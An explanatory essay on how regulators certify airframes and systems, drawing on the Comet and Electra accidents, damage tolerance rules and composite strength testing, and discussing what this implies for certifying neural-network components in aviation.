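# Certifying new airframe materials after the Comet and Electra accidents, and what it suggests for qualifying learned components

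## What certification asks of a structure and of a learned component

An airframe is the load-carrying body of an aircraft, made up of the fuselage, wings and tail. Two series of accidents changed how engineers prove a new airframe safe. In the first, the pressurised cabin of the de Havilland Comet, a British jet of the 1950s, failed from metal fatigue. In the second, the wings of the Lockheed L-188 Electra, an American propeller airliner, failed from flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow. Both aircraft were metal. Composites, which are materials of strong fibres (usually carbon or glass) held in a resin, came into large airframes later, and regulators had to work out what evidence to accept for them. Aviation now also has learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component is usually a neural network that its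 makers freeze before use. It is an open question whether the evidence that satisfies a regulator about a wing has any counterpart for such a network.

### Type certification

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, not of any single aircraft built to it. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Under part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant, normally the manufacturer, must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and certify that it has complied. It submits the design, test reports and computations. The FAA must then find that the design meets the requirements, or that other factors compensate for any shortfall and provide an equivalent level of safety. It must also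 find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so it could refuse a design that satisfies every specific rule.

Most of these rules require a result but do not specify how to show it, so the FAA publishes advisory circulars describing methods it will accept. Its circular on fibre-reinforced airframes, *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009), offers "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, and an applicant may propose another. The FAA can also accept industry standards, sometimes with changes. In *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards*, its list for small aeroplanes, one guide to analysing electrical loads is accepted only if "must" replaces "should" throughout.

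Novel designs can cause two problems under this arrangement. The existing rules may be inadequate for a novel or unusual feature, in which case the FAA prescribes special conditions. These are extra rules for that one product, written to give the same level of safety as the existing ones. In other cases the rules are adequate, but there is no agreed way to show that the new technology meets them. The FAA and the applicant work through either problem in an issue paper, which the FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2014) sets out in four stages. FAA staff state the issue and its background, then add the agency's position. The applicant replies, and the FAA writes a conclusion that defines what it will require. An issue paper can result in a special condition or an agreed method of compliance.

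The FAA does not generally certify materials or processes, though it may accept them as part of a particular aircraft. A carbon-fibre laminate therefore has no approval of its own that carries over from one aircraft to the next. A company can use strength data from a shared industry database, but it must control its material to the same specifications and test its own samples to show that it gets equivalent results.

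### What a structure has to withstand

A load is a force on the structure, such as lift bending a wing or cabin air pressing the skin outwards. Stress is that force divided by the area of material carrying it. A pull of 10,000 newtons on a strip with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres gives a stress of 100 newtons per square millimetre, and halving the cross-section doubles the stress. A part can break under one large load, but it can also crack under many repeated loads that are each too small to break it. This cracking is called fatigue.

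A composite laminate is strong along its fibres and much weaker across them. The FAA says that the material's sensitivity to its environment and its uneven make-up can make it hard to determine at what load, where and how a part will fail. The resin hardens in the mould, so the factory finishes making the material as it makes the part, and the final strength may vary greatly with the process.

The American rules for static strength use two loads. Limit load is the highest load expected in service, and ultimate load is normally 1.5 times that. *Strength and deformation* (2010), section 25.305 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load without failure for at least three seconds. If the worst expected gust puts 100 tonnes on a wing, the wing may flex at 100 tonnes but must spring back, and at 150 tonnes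 it may bend permanently but must not break for at least three seconds. Section 25.613, *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires the strength figures used in the calculation to come from enough tests to establish them statistically.

Section 25.571 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, requires the applicant to show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life. An FAA notice in the Federal Register (1998) describes two ways of dealing with fatigue. The preferred one is damage tolerance, which means showing that damaged structure stays strong enough until inspection finds the damage. The other is safe-life, which means using tests to estimate when a part could fail and retiring it before then.

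To meet these requirements, the applicant must show that the structure holds at a stated load with stated damage. The strength values involve a good deal of statistics, and judgement about probability went into the choice of loads, but the applicant does not have to calculate the chance that the wing will come off.

### What a system has to achieve

Systems, such as hydraulics, flight controls and electronics, come under a different rule, section 25.1309, which would normally cover a learned component too. The FAA revised the rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). An applicant classifies each failure condition by its effect, and the worse the effect, the rarer the condition must be. A catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single failure. The numbers below are guidelines from the FAA's accompanying circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).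 The last column gives the assurance level that industry standards normally attach to each class.

| Failure condition | Effect | Permitted likelihood | Guideline, on the order of, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
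| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ has a rather homely origin. In the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

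10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is strict. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a condition at exactly that limit would be expected 0.06 times in the fleet's 60 million hours. The FAA treats a calculated probability as some evidence, but not necessarily enough. A result below 10⁻⁹ does not settle the matter if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The limit is also not a target for the accident rate.

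The 10⁻⁹ figure that people often quote as aviation's general safety standard applies more narrowly, to systems covered by section 25.1309. That section does not apply to the structural requirements in subparts C and D of part 25, which include the load and fatigue rules, or to the performance and flight characteristics requirements in subpart B. It does apply to any system on which compliance with those requirements depends, so it covers a stall warning device but not an aircraft's natural behaviour in a stall. Its probability requirements also exclude certain failures that other sections deal with, including jammed flight controls, some brake failures and engine rotors that burst through their casings.

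The two regimes meet in section 25.302, which the FAA added in the same revision. Some systems affect the loads on a structure, for instance by moving control surfaces to soften a gust. The applicant must then check the structure with the system failed, using a safety factor that depends on how likely the failed state is. For the rest of the flight after a failure, that likelihood is

Q = T × P,

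where P is the probability of the failure per hour and T is the average time, in hours, that the aircraft spends in the failed state. A failure with P = 10⁻⁵ that lasts two hours on average gives Q = 2 × 10⁻⁵. If P exceeds 10⁻³ per flight hour, the full factor of 1.5 applies. A learned component that relieved loads on a wing would fall under section 25.1309 and would enter the structural calculation as well. Its failure probability would then have a direct bearing on how strong the wing had to be, and somebody would have to supply a believable number.

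### Errors, and assurance levels

Such a number is easiest to find for parts that fail at random, like pumps and relays. A design mistake, by contrast, is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers used to catch mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA accepts that for complex systems this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The substitute is development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous this work has to be.

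Assurance levels express the rigour of the process, from A for an item whose failure could be catastrophic down to D for one whose failure would have minor effects. Level A software has been through the most demanding process, and regulators accept that process in place of a measured failure rate, which nobody knows how to obtain.

Certifying software mostly means tracing code back to requirements. Suppose a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. An engineer writes that down as a requirement, a programmer turns it into a few lines of code, and a tester tries cases on either side of 500 feet. A reviewer can then trace any line of the program back to the requirement that justifies it. Structural coverage, a record of which parts of the code the tests exercised, helps check this process. A branch that no test reached may point to a missing test, a missing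 requirement, or code that no requirement calls for. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, requires no structural coverage at level D and increasingly thorough coverage from level C to level A.

### How engineers make a learned component, and where tracing stops

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

h = g(Wx + b),

where W and b hold adjustable numbers, the weights and biases, and g is a fixed function that bends the result so that stacked layers can represent more than a straight line. In supervised learning, the commonest kind of training, engineers collect examples with known right answers. A program runs the examples through the network, computes an error L, and shifts each weight w a little in the direction that reduces it:

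w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. It repeats this a great many times. The engineers keep other examples back, so that they can test the network on data that did not shape its weights.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the usual practice of training a model on the ground with powerful computers, then running a fixed copy on modest equipment in the aircraft. Moving the model from one to the other can introduce small discrepancies, so EASA expects applicants to document the conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. A later change of hardware requires a new analysis of its effects. The FAA will begin with "learned" models only, leaving aside "learning" ones, which keep adapting in service.

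Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a frozen network responds consistently to similar inputs. Engineers can also state what the whole network should achieve, but a reviewer cannot trace the 40,000th weight to a requirement that explains why it is 0.037 and not 0.051. Test coverage is an even greater problem. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 per cent, and the score no longer distinguishes a thorough set of tests from a trivial one.

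SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), written by a joint European and American standards committee, examined the mismatch. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional development assurance was not sufficient on its own. In response, EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, the two most critical. The committee's planned standard, still in draft when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025, would cover only levels C and D in its first release, and there was no agreement on the levels above.

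The American example is a level D function from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces a heavier conventional calculation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain (the range of conditions in which it is meant to work), an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on the method of compliance in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this as proof that existing processes can certify novel algorithms. The example is better evidence that issue papers work than that neural networks can be certified for critical roles, because the pilot can ignore a poor suggestion and level D is the only one of the four levels where the coverage problem does not arise.

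The agencies also differ over what to examine. EASA has built its guidance around "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data and training. The FAA has worried that the draft standard emphasises the development process at the expense of evaluating the finished model. Airframe engineers do both, since they control how a factory makes panels and also test panels until they break. But Bezzecchi and colleagues draw their comparison with conventional software and do not mention composites. The parallel between a trained network and a carbon-fibre wing is an inference from two bodies of rules that developed separately, and it has to be justified for each kind of evidence.

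A test wing that survives 150 per cent of limit load will never fly. The result applies to the wings that carry passengers only if the factory builds them the same way, the loads they meet stay within the limit, and nothing has damaged them since they were built. Similarly, a network's success on ten thousand test cases applies in service only if the aircraft carries the same frozen model and future inputs resemble those in the test. A regulator therefore has to ask what each piece of evidence, whether a broken specimen, a proof, a factory record or a year of trouble-free service, shows about the next flight.

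## What the Comet and Electra investigations found

De Havilland, the Comet's maker, had more test evidence for the aircraft's cabin than any regulator required. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day, where the cabin air pushed outwards on the skin at about 8.25 pounds per square inch. Engineers call this working pressure difference P. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and allowed the material to reach its ultimate strength at 2P. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

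The company went so far because its engineers believed that a cabin which survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P. The Air Registration Board, which set Britain's technical requirements, agreed. The engineers built two cabin sections and closed the open ends with stiff bulkheads. They pressurised the front section about 30 times to between P and 2P, and another 2,000 times to slightly more than P.

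The Comet entered passenger service in May 1952. Soon afterwards engineers began to doubt that a strong cabin would necessarily withstand repeated pressurisation, and in June 1953 the board proposed a test of 15,000 pressure cycles. De Havilland pressurised its front test section to the working pressure, P, another 16,000 times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company wanted 10,000 flights from each aircraft, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

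### Two losses, with a return to service between them

On 10 January 1954 a Comet registered G-ALYP left Rome for London. About 20 minutes later, as it climbed towards 27,000 feet, a radio message from the crew broke off mid-sentence and the aircraft fell into the sea near Elba. All 35 people on board died. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

The operator, British Overseas Airways Corporation, suspended its Comet services. A committee from the airline, the maker and the Air Registration Board then listed the possible causes: flutter of the control surfaces, structural failure in gusts, faulty flying controls, fatigue, explosive decompression and engine fire. It considered fire the most likely. When the committee considered fatigue, it thought mainly of the wing, because a prototype's wing had just cracked under test after the equivalent of 6,700 flying hours. Gusts load a wing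 many times in each flight, whereas a cabin normally goes through one pressure cycle. De Havilland's designers thought their long test had removed any doubt about the cabin's fatigue life. When the committee considered decompression, it worried about the window panels and had no reason to suspect the main structure.

The airline and the maker modified the fleet accordingly. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". A separate advisory board recommended a return to normal service but admitted that nobody had found the cause. Flights resumed on 23 March, with much of the wreckage still on the seabed. On 8 April Comet G-ALYY, which had made 900 pressurised flights, broke up while climbing out of Rome and fell into the sea near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

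### The tank test and the wreckage

A second Comet had broken up with all the modifications in place, so many of the causes they addressed now looked unlikely. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research centre at Farnborough, took over the investigation. Ten days after the Naples crash, its director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to put a whole cabin through repeated simulated flights.

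The test aircraft, G-ALYU, had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. Engineers enclosed the fuselage in a tank and filled both with water, so that the weight of the water inside did not distort the structure. They raised the cabin pressure by pumping in more water. Because water hardly compresses, a rupture would be mild, whereas a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. In each simulated flight, the engineers pressurised the cabin once and bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 flights, they raised the pressure to 1⅓P.

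After 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060, the cabin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window. Algae in the water had stained part of the fracture, which meant that a crack had been open for several cycles before the cabin split. The total overstated the cabin's life in service because the test left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. One of the establishment's engineers thought it might be equivalent to about 2,500 flights in service.

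Strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, gave an estimated stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the window's edge at normal cabin pressure. The alloy broke at about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000. The inquiry's technical assessors warned against comparing the two stress estimates directly, because de Havilland's was an average over two or three inches of skin and the new one was a peak. They still concluded that the peak was far higher than the company had suspected.

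None of this proved what had happened at Elba. The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, W. Tye, thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail after about 1,000 flights if the average life was 3,000. The establishment replied that, among nominally identical structures under high stress, the longest-lived could be expected to last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. The lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of only 3.4 (3,060 ÷ 900). Tye accepted that the cabin had burst, but held that the tank test by itself showed only that fatigue was a possible cause. He thought fatigue would become the most probable cause once investigators had eliminated everything else.

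The wreckage provided evidence that ruling out other causes could not. Salvage crews recovered about 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft. Pieces of the cabin had left paint marks and scratches across both wings, in a pattern that was possible only if the wings were still whole, so the cabin had burst before the wings broke. Investigators released wooden models from a balloon to check how the aircraft would have broken up, then widened the search along its flight path. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole.

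B. Jablonsky, who worked mainly with wooden propellers, offered the court a rival theory that temperature changes had broken the glue fastening the skin to its stiffeners. The court rejected this because De Havilland had used the same glue for years on other aircraft without trouble, and the joints in G-ALYU were sound even after it burst.

Investigators had almost no wreckage to examine from the Naples accident because it lay about 3,300 feet down. According to Hansard (1955), the minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer on the cause. Fatigue is a good inference from the Elba accident and the similar circumstances at Naples. Some accounts group an earlier Comet loss, near Calcutta in 1953, with these accidents, but its official cause remains a violent thunderstorm.

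### The square windows

The Elba Comet's fracture began in the roof, near the rear one of two cut-outs for the aerials of a radio direction finder. The court thought it most likely started at a bolt hole close to a corner of that cut-out. The hole was bevelled so that the bolt head would sit flush, and Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, note that the bevel left a knife-edge of metal around it. In *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, the consultancy Aerossurance lists the popular claim that the Comets crashed because they had square passenger windows among the common errors about the aircraft.

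The court blamed the general level of stress around all the cut-outs, which was too high for a structure that was bound to contain small local weaknesses such as bolt holes. Rounding the passenger windows would not have saved G-ALYP. The popular account, which blames the shape of the windows, has some truth in it, because stress concentrates at a tight corner in any opening, and both G-ALYU and de Havilland's test section cracked at the corners of windows.

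### Why the maker's test misled it

| Cabin | Highest pressure before failure | Pressure cycles at failure | Where the fracture began |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front test section | 2P | About 18,000, of which 16,000 in the 1953 fatigue test | Corner of a window |
| G-ALYU, water tank | 1⅓P | 3,060 | Corner of an escape-hatch window |
| G-ALYP, Elba | 1⅓P | 1,290 | Roof aerial cut-out |
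| G-ALYY, Naples | Below 2P | 900 | Unknown |

The test section lasted about twenty times as long as the Naples aircraft, a large difference to attribute to ordinary variation. De Havilland's reason for distrusting the new stress figure helps explain it. If the stress at the window's edge was 43,000 pounds per square inch at P, it should have been 86,000 at 2P, about 30 per cent more than the alloy could bear, yet the test section had survived 2P.

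The assessors answered that stress at such a spot does not keep rising in proportion to pressure. The alloy was ductile, so the most heavily loaded metal stretched permanently and passed some of its load to the metal around it. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched patch. The patch then began each cycle in compression and reached a lower peak of tension, which greatly slows fatigue cracking. Engineers call this permanent deformation cold-working. The FAA's accident-lessons account, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, gives it as a large part of the reason the test section lasted 16,000 cycles.

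The strength test had therefore made De Havilland's specimen more resistant to fatigue, and no Comet in service had been pressurised to 2P. Cold-working was probably only part of the explanation. The assessors pointed out that the test section was incomplete, and that the bulkhead at its open end was close enough to the windows to change the stresses around them. They could not say whether this made the section stronger or weaker.

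The court did not blame the company, which had followed what was then regarded as good practice. A British rule already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be extremely remote, so the regulators had asked for the right result and accepted the wrong way of showing it. They corrected this on 1 July 1956. Under the revised rule, which the FAA quotes, the fatigue test had to use a whole cabin that had not already been through strength tests. (Engineers who train neural networks keep their test data apart from their training data for a similar reason.)

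### The Electra's wings

The Lockheed Electra had four turboprops, which are gas turbines that drive propellers. On 29 September 1959, a Braniff Airways Electra lost its left wing in calm air over Buffalo, Texas, killing all 34 people on board. The aircraft had flown only 132 hours. On 17 March 1960, a Northwest Airlines Electra lost its right wing in severe turbulence near Cannelton, Indiana, killing 63 people.

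The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated American air accidents, found no fatigue cracks in either wreck. Its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1961) on the Indiana crash describes saw-toothed fractures across the lower wing skin and scratches where broken parts had rubbed together, showing that loads had reversed rapidly during the break-up. The wing had folded towards the rear, whereas a single upward gust would have folded it upwards. The outboard propellers had also swung about violently before they tore loose. The board concluded that the wing had fluttered.

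This was puzzling because all of Lockheed's flutter tests and calculations for certification had shown the Electra to be free of flutter at and above its normal speeds. Air flowing over the wing took energy out of any vibration, so something had to be putting energy in faster. Analysis showed that the control surfaces could not drive the vibration strongly enough, which left the propellers as the remaining possible source.

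A spinning propeller is a gyroscope, so when pushed it moves at right angles to the push. If a gust tips the propeller upwards, the engine mount forces it back down, and the gyroscopic effect turns that force into a swing to the left. The mount resists this swing too, which produces a dip, then a swing to the right, then a rise. The propeller's hub has then moved in a small circle, in the opposite direction to the propeller's spin. The board called this motion whirl mode, and on a sound mount it dies out almost at once.

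On a damaged mount it can grow. The weakened structure gives the propeller more room to wobble, and the wobble damages the structure further. The wobble also slows down as stiffness is lost. For a simple spring-mounted object the frequency is

f = (1/2π) √(k/I),

where k is the stiffness of the mount and I is the object's resistance to being turned. With an intact mount the Electra's propeller wobbled at about 5 cycles per second. The wing's natural frequency was about 3.5 in twisting and 2 in bending, so at first the two motions were out of step.

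The intact mount had a stiffness of 15.9 million inch-pounds per radian, and at that value whirl mode could not drive the wing at any speed below 120 per cent of the design dive speed. Below about 8 million, it could do so at cruising speed. Putting those two stiffnesses into the simple formula gives

5 × √(8 ÷ 15.9) ≈ 3.5 cycles per second,

which is the frequency at which the wing twists. The formula leaves out the gyroscopic effect, so the close match is partly luck, but it does show why losing half the stiffness mattered so much. In the board's account, propeller and wing locked together at about 3 cycles per second and each kept the other moving. The whole process, from the first wobble to destruction, could take as little as 20 to 40 seconds.

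### Finding the mechanism, and flying in the meantime

After the Indiana crash, the FAA asked Lockheed to re-examine the entire design, with help from Boeing, Douglas and NASA. Lockheed measured the stiffness of a real Electra from the propellers to the fuselage, flew instrumented aircraft and repeated its flutter calculations by two independent methods. It tested a model nacelle (the housing around an engine) and a half-model of the aircraft in its own wind tunnel. Engineers also tested a one-eighth-scale model of the complete aircraft in NASA's 19-foot tunnel at Langley. When they softened the outboard engine mounts, the propellers began to wobble and set the wings flapping (FAA, *Lockheed L-188 Electra*).

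The review also found two errors in the original design. Lockheed had left out some of the loads on the wing's inner ribs, and it had misjudged how the outboard nacelles moved in turbulence, which twisted the wing more than it had assumed. When the Electra was first certified, engineers measured vibration stresses only on the inboard propellers, which experience suggested were more critical. Before the review, tests with another make of propeller had shown that the outboard ones carried more stress.

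The Electras kept flying during the investigation, but more slowly. On 20 March 1960 the FAA cut the maximum cruising speed from 324 knots to 275. Both lost aircraft were thought to have been flying at about 275 knots when they broke up, so on 25 March the FAA cut it again to 225, with an absolute limit of 245. Operators also had to inspect every wing within 30 days and leave the autopilot off until Lockheed had modified it. Lockheed then redesigned the mounts and nacelles and strengthened the wing, and no Electra has since crashed because of whirl mode.

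Investigators never established what had weakened the mounts. In the Indiana case, the board thought the wing, and perhaps the nacelles, most probably had earlier damage that nobody had noticed. Some passengers described the previous landing, at Chicago, as very hard, while others thought it normal. The board had even less evidence for the Texas crash. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1961) on that accident states that there was "no positive indication of the cause". The board arrived at whirl mode by ruling out other explanations and comparing the crash with the Indiana one. Witness accounts supported this explanation, because people on the ground had heard a tremendous noise about 33 seconds, on average, before the fuel caught fire. Whirl mode would have taken 20 to 40 seconds to destroy the wing, with the propeller tips approaching the speed of sound.

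The FAA later gave a more definite account, treating mounts broken by hard landings as a major cause of both accidents. It attributed the hard landings to pilots used to older aircraft, who tended to cut the power too early and drop the Electra onto the runway. This explanation is plausible for the Indiana accident but goes beyond the evidence for the Texas one, where the board found no record of a hard landing and no damage that clearly came before the break-up.

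A change to the flutter rule in October 1964 required manufacturers to account for the forces that arise when a propeller tilts or shifts, and to show that the aircraft stayed stable after structural failures, including a failed engine mount. The same requirements entered part 25 of the federal regulations a month later as section 25.629, with a defined range of speeds in which the aircraft had to be free from flutter. Lockheed's original analysis was sound for an undamaged Electra but would not have satisfied the new rule.

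### From safe-life to damage tolerance

Fatigue rules moved in the same direction, over a longer period. The Comet was a safe-life design. Wanhill and colleagues explain that cracks sometimes appeared much earlier than analysis predicted, so this approach could guarantee safety only with service lives too short to be economic. From the late 1950s, airliner designers turned to fail-safe structures with several load paths, so that if one member broke, its neighbours would carry the load until someone found the break. Later analysis suggests that the Comet's cabin could have tolerated a long, obvious crack midway between the openings in its frames, but not one along the line of those openings, where it would have needed extra straps to stop the crack.

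The American air force found a different weakness in safe-life in 1969, when an F-111 bomber lost a wing after 107 flying hours. The maker had missed a flaw 23 millimetres long in a steel fitting. In 1974 the air force responded by requiring designers to assume that every new structure already contained cracks. At a bolt hole, they might have to assume a crack of 1.27 millimetres. In a structure that inspectors could reach, such a crack had to take at least two inspection periods to grow to a dangerous size. If calculation and tests showed that this would take 8,000 flights, inspectors had to check the structure at least every 4,000.

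Civil aviation came to a similar view after an accident to a fail-safe design. On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter belonging to Dan-Air, a British airline, lost its right tailplane on approach to Lusaka, Zambia. The spar that failed was designed so that one of its several members could break without bringing down the aircraft. But Boeing had expected any cracks to start at the spar's attachment lugs, and inspectors concentrated on those. The crack started at a fastener hole in the upper member. Visual inspection would not have revealed it until that member had broken through, and the remaining members could not then carry the load long enough for anyone to find the break.

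Boeing had also stiffened this version of the tailplane by replacing much of its aluminium top skin with stainless steel. The rules of the time did not require a new full-scale fatigue test for the change, and nobody ran one. After the accident, a full-scale test reproduced the failure.

In 1978 the FAA amended section 25.571 to introduce damage tolerance. The FAA counts the 707 and the Electra among the accidents that led to the change, though it says the Electra was not directly related to it. Regulators later used the damage tolerance principle to sort damage to composites into categories.

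Ten years later, on 28 April 1988, an accident to a Boeing 737 exposed another gap. Aloha Airlines flight 243 lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof while climbing over Hawaii, but the crew landed the aircraft. It had made 89,680 landings on short island routes in warm, salty air. Boeing had both glued and riveted the joints between skin panels, and this time the glue was at fault. It had bonded poorly, moisture got in, and the rivets took loads that the glue should have carried. The rivet holes had bevelled knife-edges, like the Comet's bolt hole. Small cracks grew from many holes in the same row and joined up.

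A fail-safe structure can cope with one long crack because the material beyond the crack's tips is sound. On the Aloha aircraft, that material contained other cracks, and the straps that should have stopped the tear had come unglued. An engineer named Swift had written about the danger less than a year before the accident, and the airline's inspections should have caught the damage. In 2011 the FAA introduced a limit of validity for large airliners, based on full-scale tests of when such widespread cracking begins. Wanhill and colleagues regard this as in effect a return to the safe-life approach.

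### Diagnosis, and the case of a learned system

Engineers learned from the accidents about mechanisms that their tests had left out. After Elba and the tank test, nobody could argue that a cabin which survived 2P was safe from fatigue. But an accident cannot show that the list of mechanisms is now complete. The committee of January 1954 had a sensible list, but it left out cabin fatigue because a test had apparently ruled that out. Boeing did consider cracks in the 707's tail, but expected them in another place. Knowing all about the Comet would not have led anyone to soften the engine mounts on a wind-tunnel model of the Electra.

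The diagnosis for Elba is the strongest, because investigators found where the fracture probably began, produced the same type of failure in a tank and could explain it from the stress in the metal. The diagnoses for Naples and Texas are reasonable, but each relies heavily on the crash's resemblance to a better-documented one and would not have been convincing alone.

One of the best-documented failures of a system with learned components occurred in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which had by then taken over accident investigation in the United States, published its report in 2019.

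The investigators had far better records than anyone had at Elba. The car's logs showed that its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited a second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless emergency braking.

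The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the delay. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software identified the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

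Much of this is as good as the Elba diagnosis. The discarded history and the one-second delay were specific design decisions that engineers could find, explain as contributing factors and remove. Replaying the data served the same purpose as the water tank, at far less expense. But these faults were in the conventional program around the learned component. The board recorded which labels the classifier produced but did not trace them to its training data or weights.

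To take the diagnosis further, engineers could alter the recorded scene, for example by removing the bicycle, and see whether the label changed. They could also count the examples of people pushing bicycles in the training data, add more, retrain the network and run the scene again. If the new network gave the right answer, they would have good evidence that a shortage of examples had contributed to the error, which is a cause in some sense and useful to know in practice.

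An explanation of why a classifier made an error is still a weaker finding than the one about the Comet. The mechanics that explained the stress at one cut-out apply to every cut-out in every pressurised cabin, so other designers could use the result to check their own drawings. No comparable theory predicts which other scenes a classifier will get wrong for the same reason. The repair is also harder to confine. Lockheed could stiffen an engine mount and calculate the effect on the wing, whereas retraining a network can change weights throughout it, including those behind answers that used to be right. Engineers would have to retest the network across its whole operational design domain, even if they were sure why the old one had failed.

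## Statistical tests of composite specimens

De Havilland knew how strong the Comet's alloy was but misjudged the stress in it. Engineers have to do far more work to find a composite's strength. It depends on direction, environment and manufacture, and varies more from specimen to specimen than a metal's does, according to the FAA's *Assessment of Probabilistic Certification Methodology for Composite Structures*.

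### Why one strength figure is not enough

A laminate is a stack of thin layers, called plies, each with its fibres running in set directions. Makers of large airliners lay the fibres in four directions: along the main load, across it, and at 45 degrees to either side. The laminate can fail because the fibres break, the resin cracks or the plies separate. Which happens first depends on the load, the conditions and any defects already present.

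Feraboli's *Composite Materials Strength Determination Within the Current Certification Methodology for Aircraft Structures* reports that the scatter in strength is about 6 to 10 per cent when the fibres govern the failure and 11 to 18 per cent when the resin does. Designers therefore use enough fibres in enough directions to carry the load. This narrows their choice of laminates but makes the strength more predictable.

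Only resin, not fibre, holds one ply of a laminate to the next, so the laminate is weak against forces that pull its layers apart. These forces can arise in an assembled structure even when the intended loads all run along the skin. MIL-HDBK-3F's *Building Block Approach for Composite Structures*, a chapter of the American military handbook on composites, describes them as the most difficult loads to design for. No general theory predicts composite failure well enough to replace testing.

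Resin also absorbs water from the air, and damp resin softens at a lower temperature. The FAA says that hot, wet conditions can be critical for some failure modes while cold, dry ones are worse for others, so there is no single worst case to test. *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems* (Tomblin, Ng and Raju, 2001) specifies four test conditions. Three are dry, at −54 °C, room temperature and 82 °C. For the fourth, laboratories keep specimens in air at 85 per cent humidity until they stop gaining weight, then break them at 82 °C. The FAA accepts quicker ways of ageing a specimen, but applicants should avoid heat that cures the resin further, because the specimen would no longer represent the material in the aircraft.

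In a worked example by Tomblin and colleagues, average strength was 98,200 pounds per square inch at room temperature, 78,500 when hot and dry, and 61,100 when hot and wet. A designer who relied on the room-temperature figure would overestimate the hot, wet strength by about 60 per cent.

Bolt holes reduce the usable strength further. Feraboli explains that manufacturers normally size parts using specimens with holes, tested in the worst combination of temperature and moisture. After these reductions, the design strength is a small fraction of what the material's supplier advertises.

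### A-basis and B-basis values

An allowable is a strength value, set statistically from tests, that designers may rely on. The two standard kinds are B-basis and A-basis values. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 90 per cent of the population exceeds the B-basis value and at least 99 per cent exceeds the A-basis value. The population here is every specimen that could be made from the material and tested in the same way.

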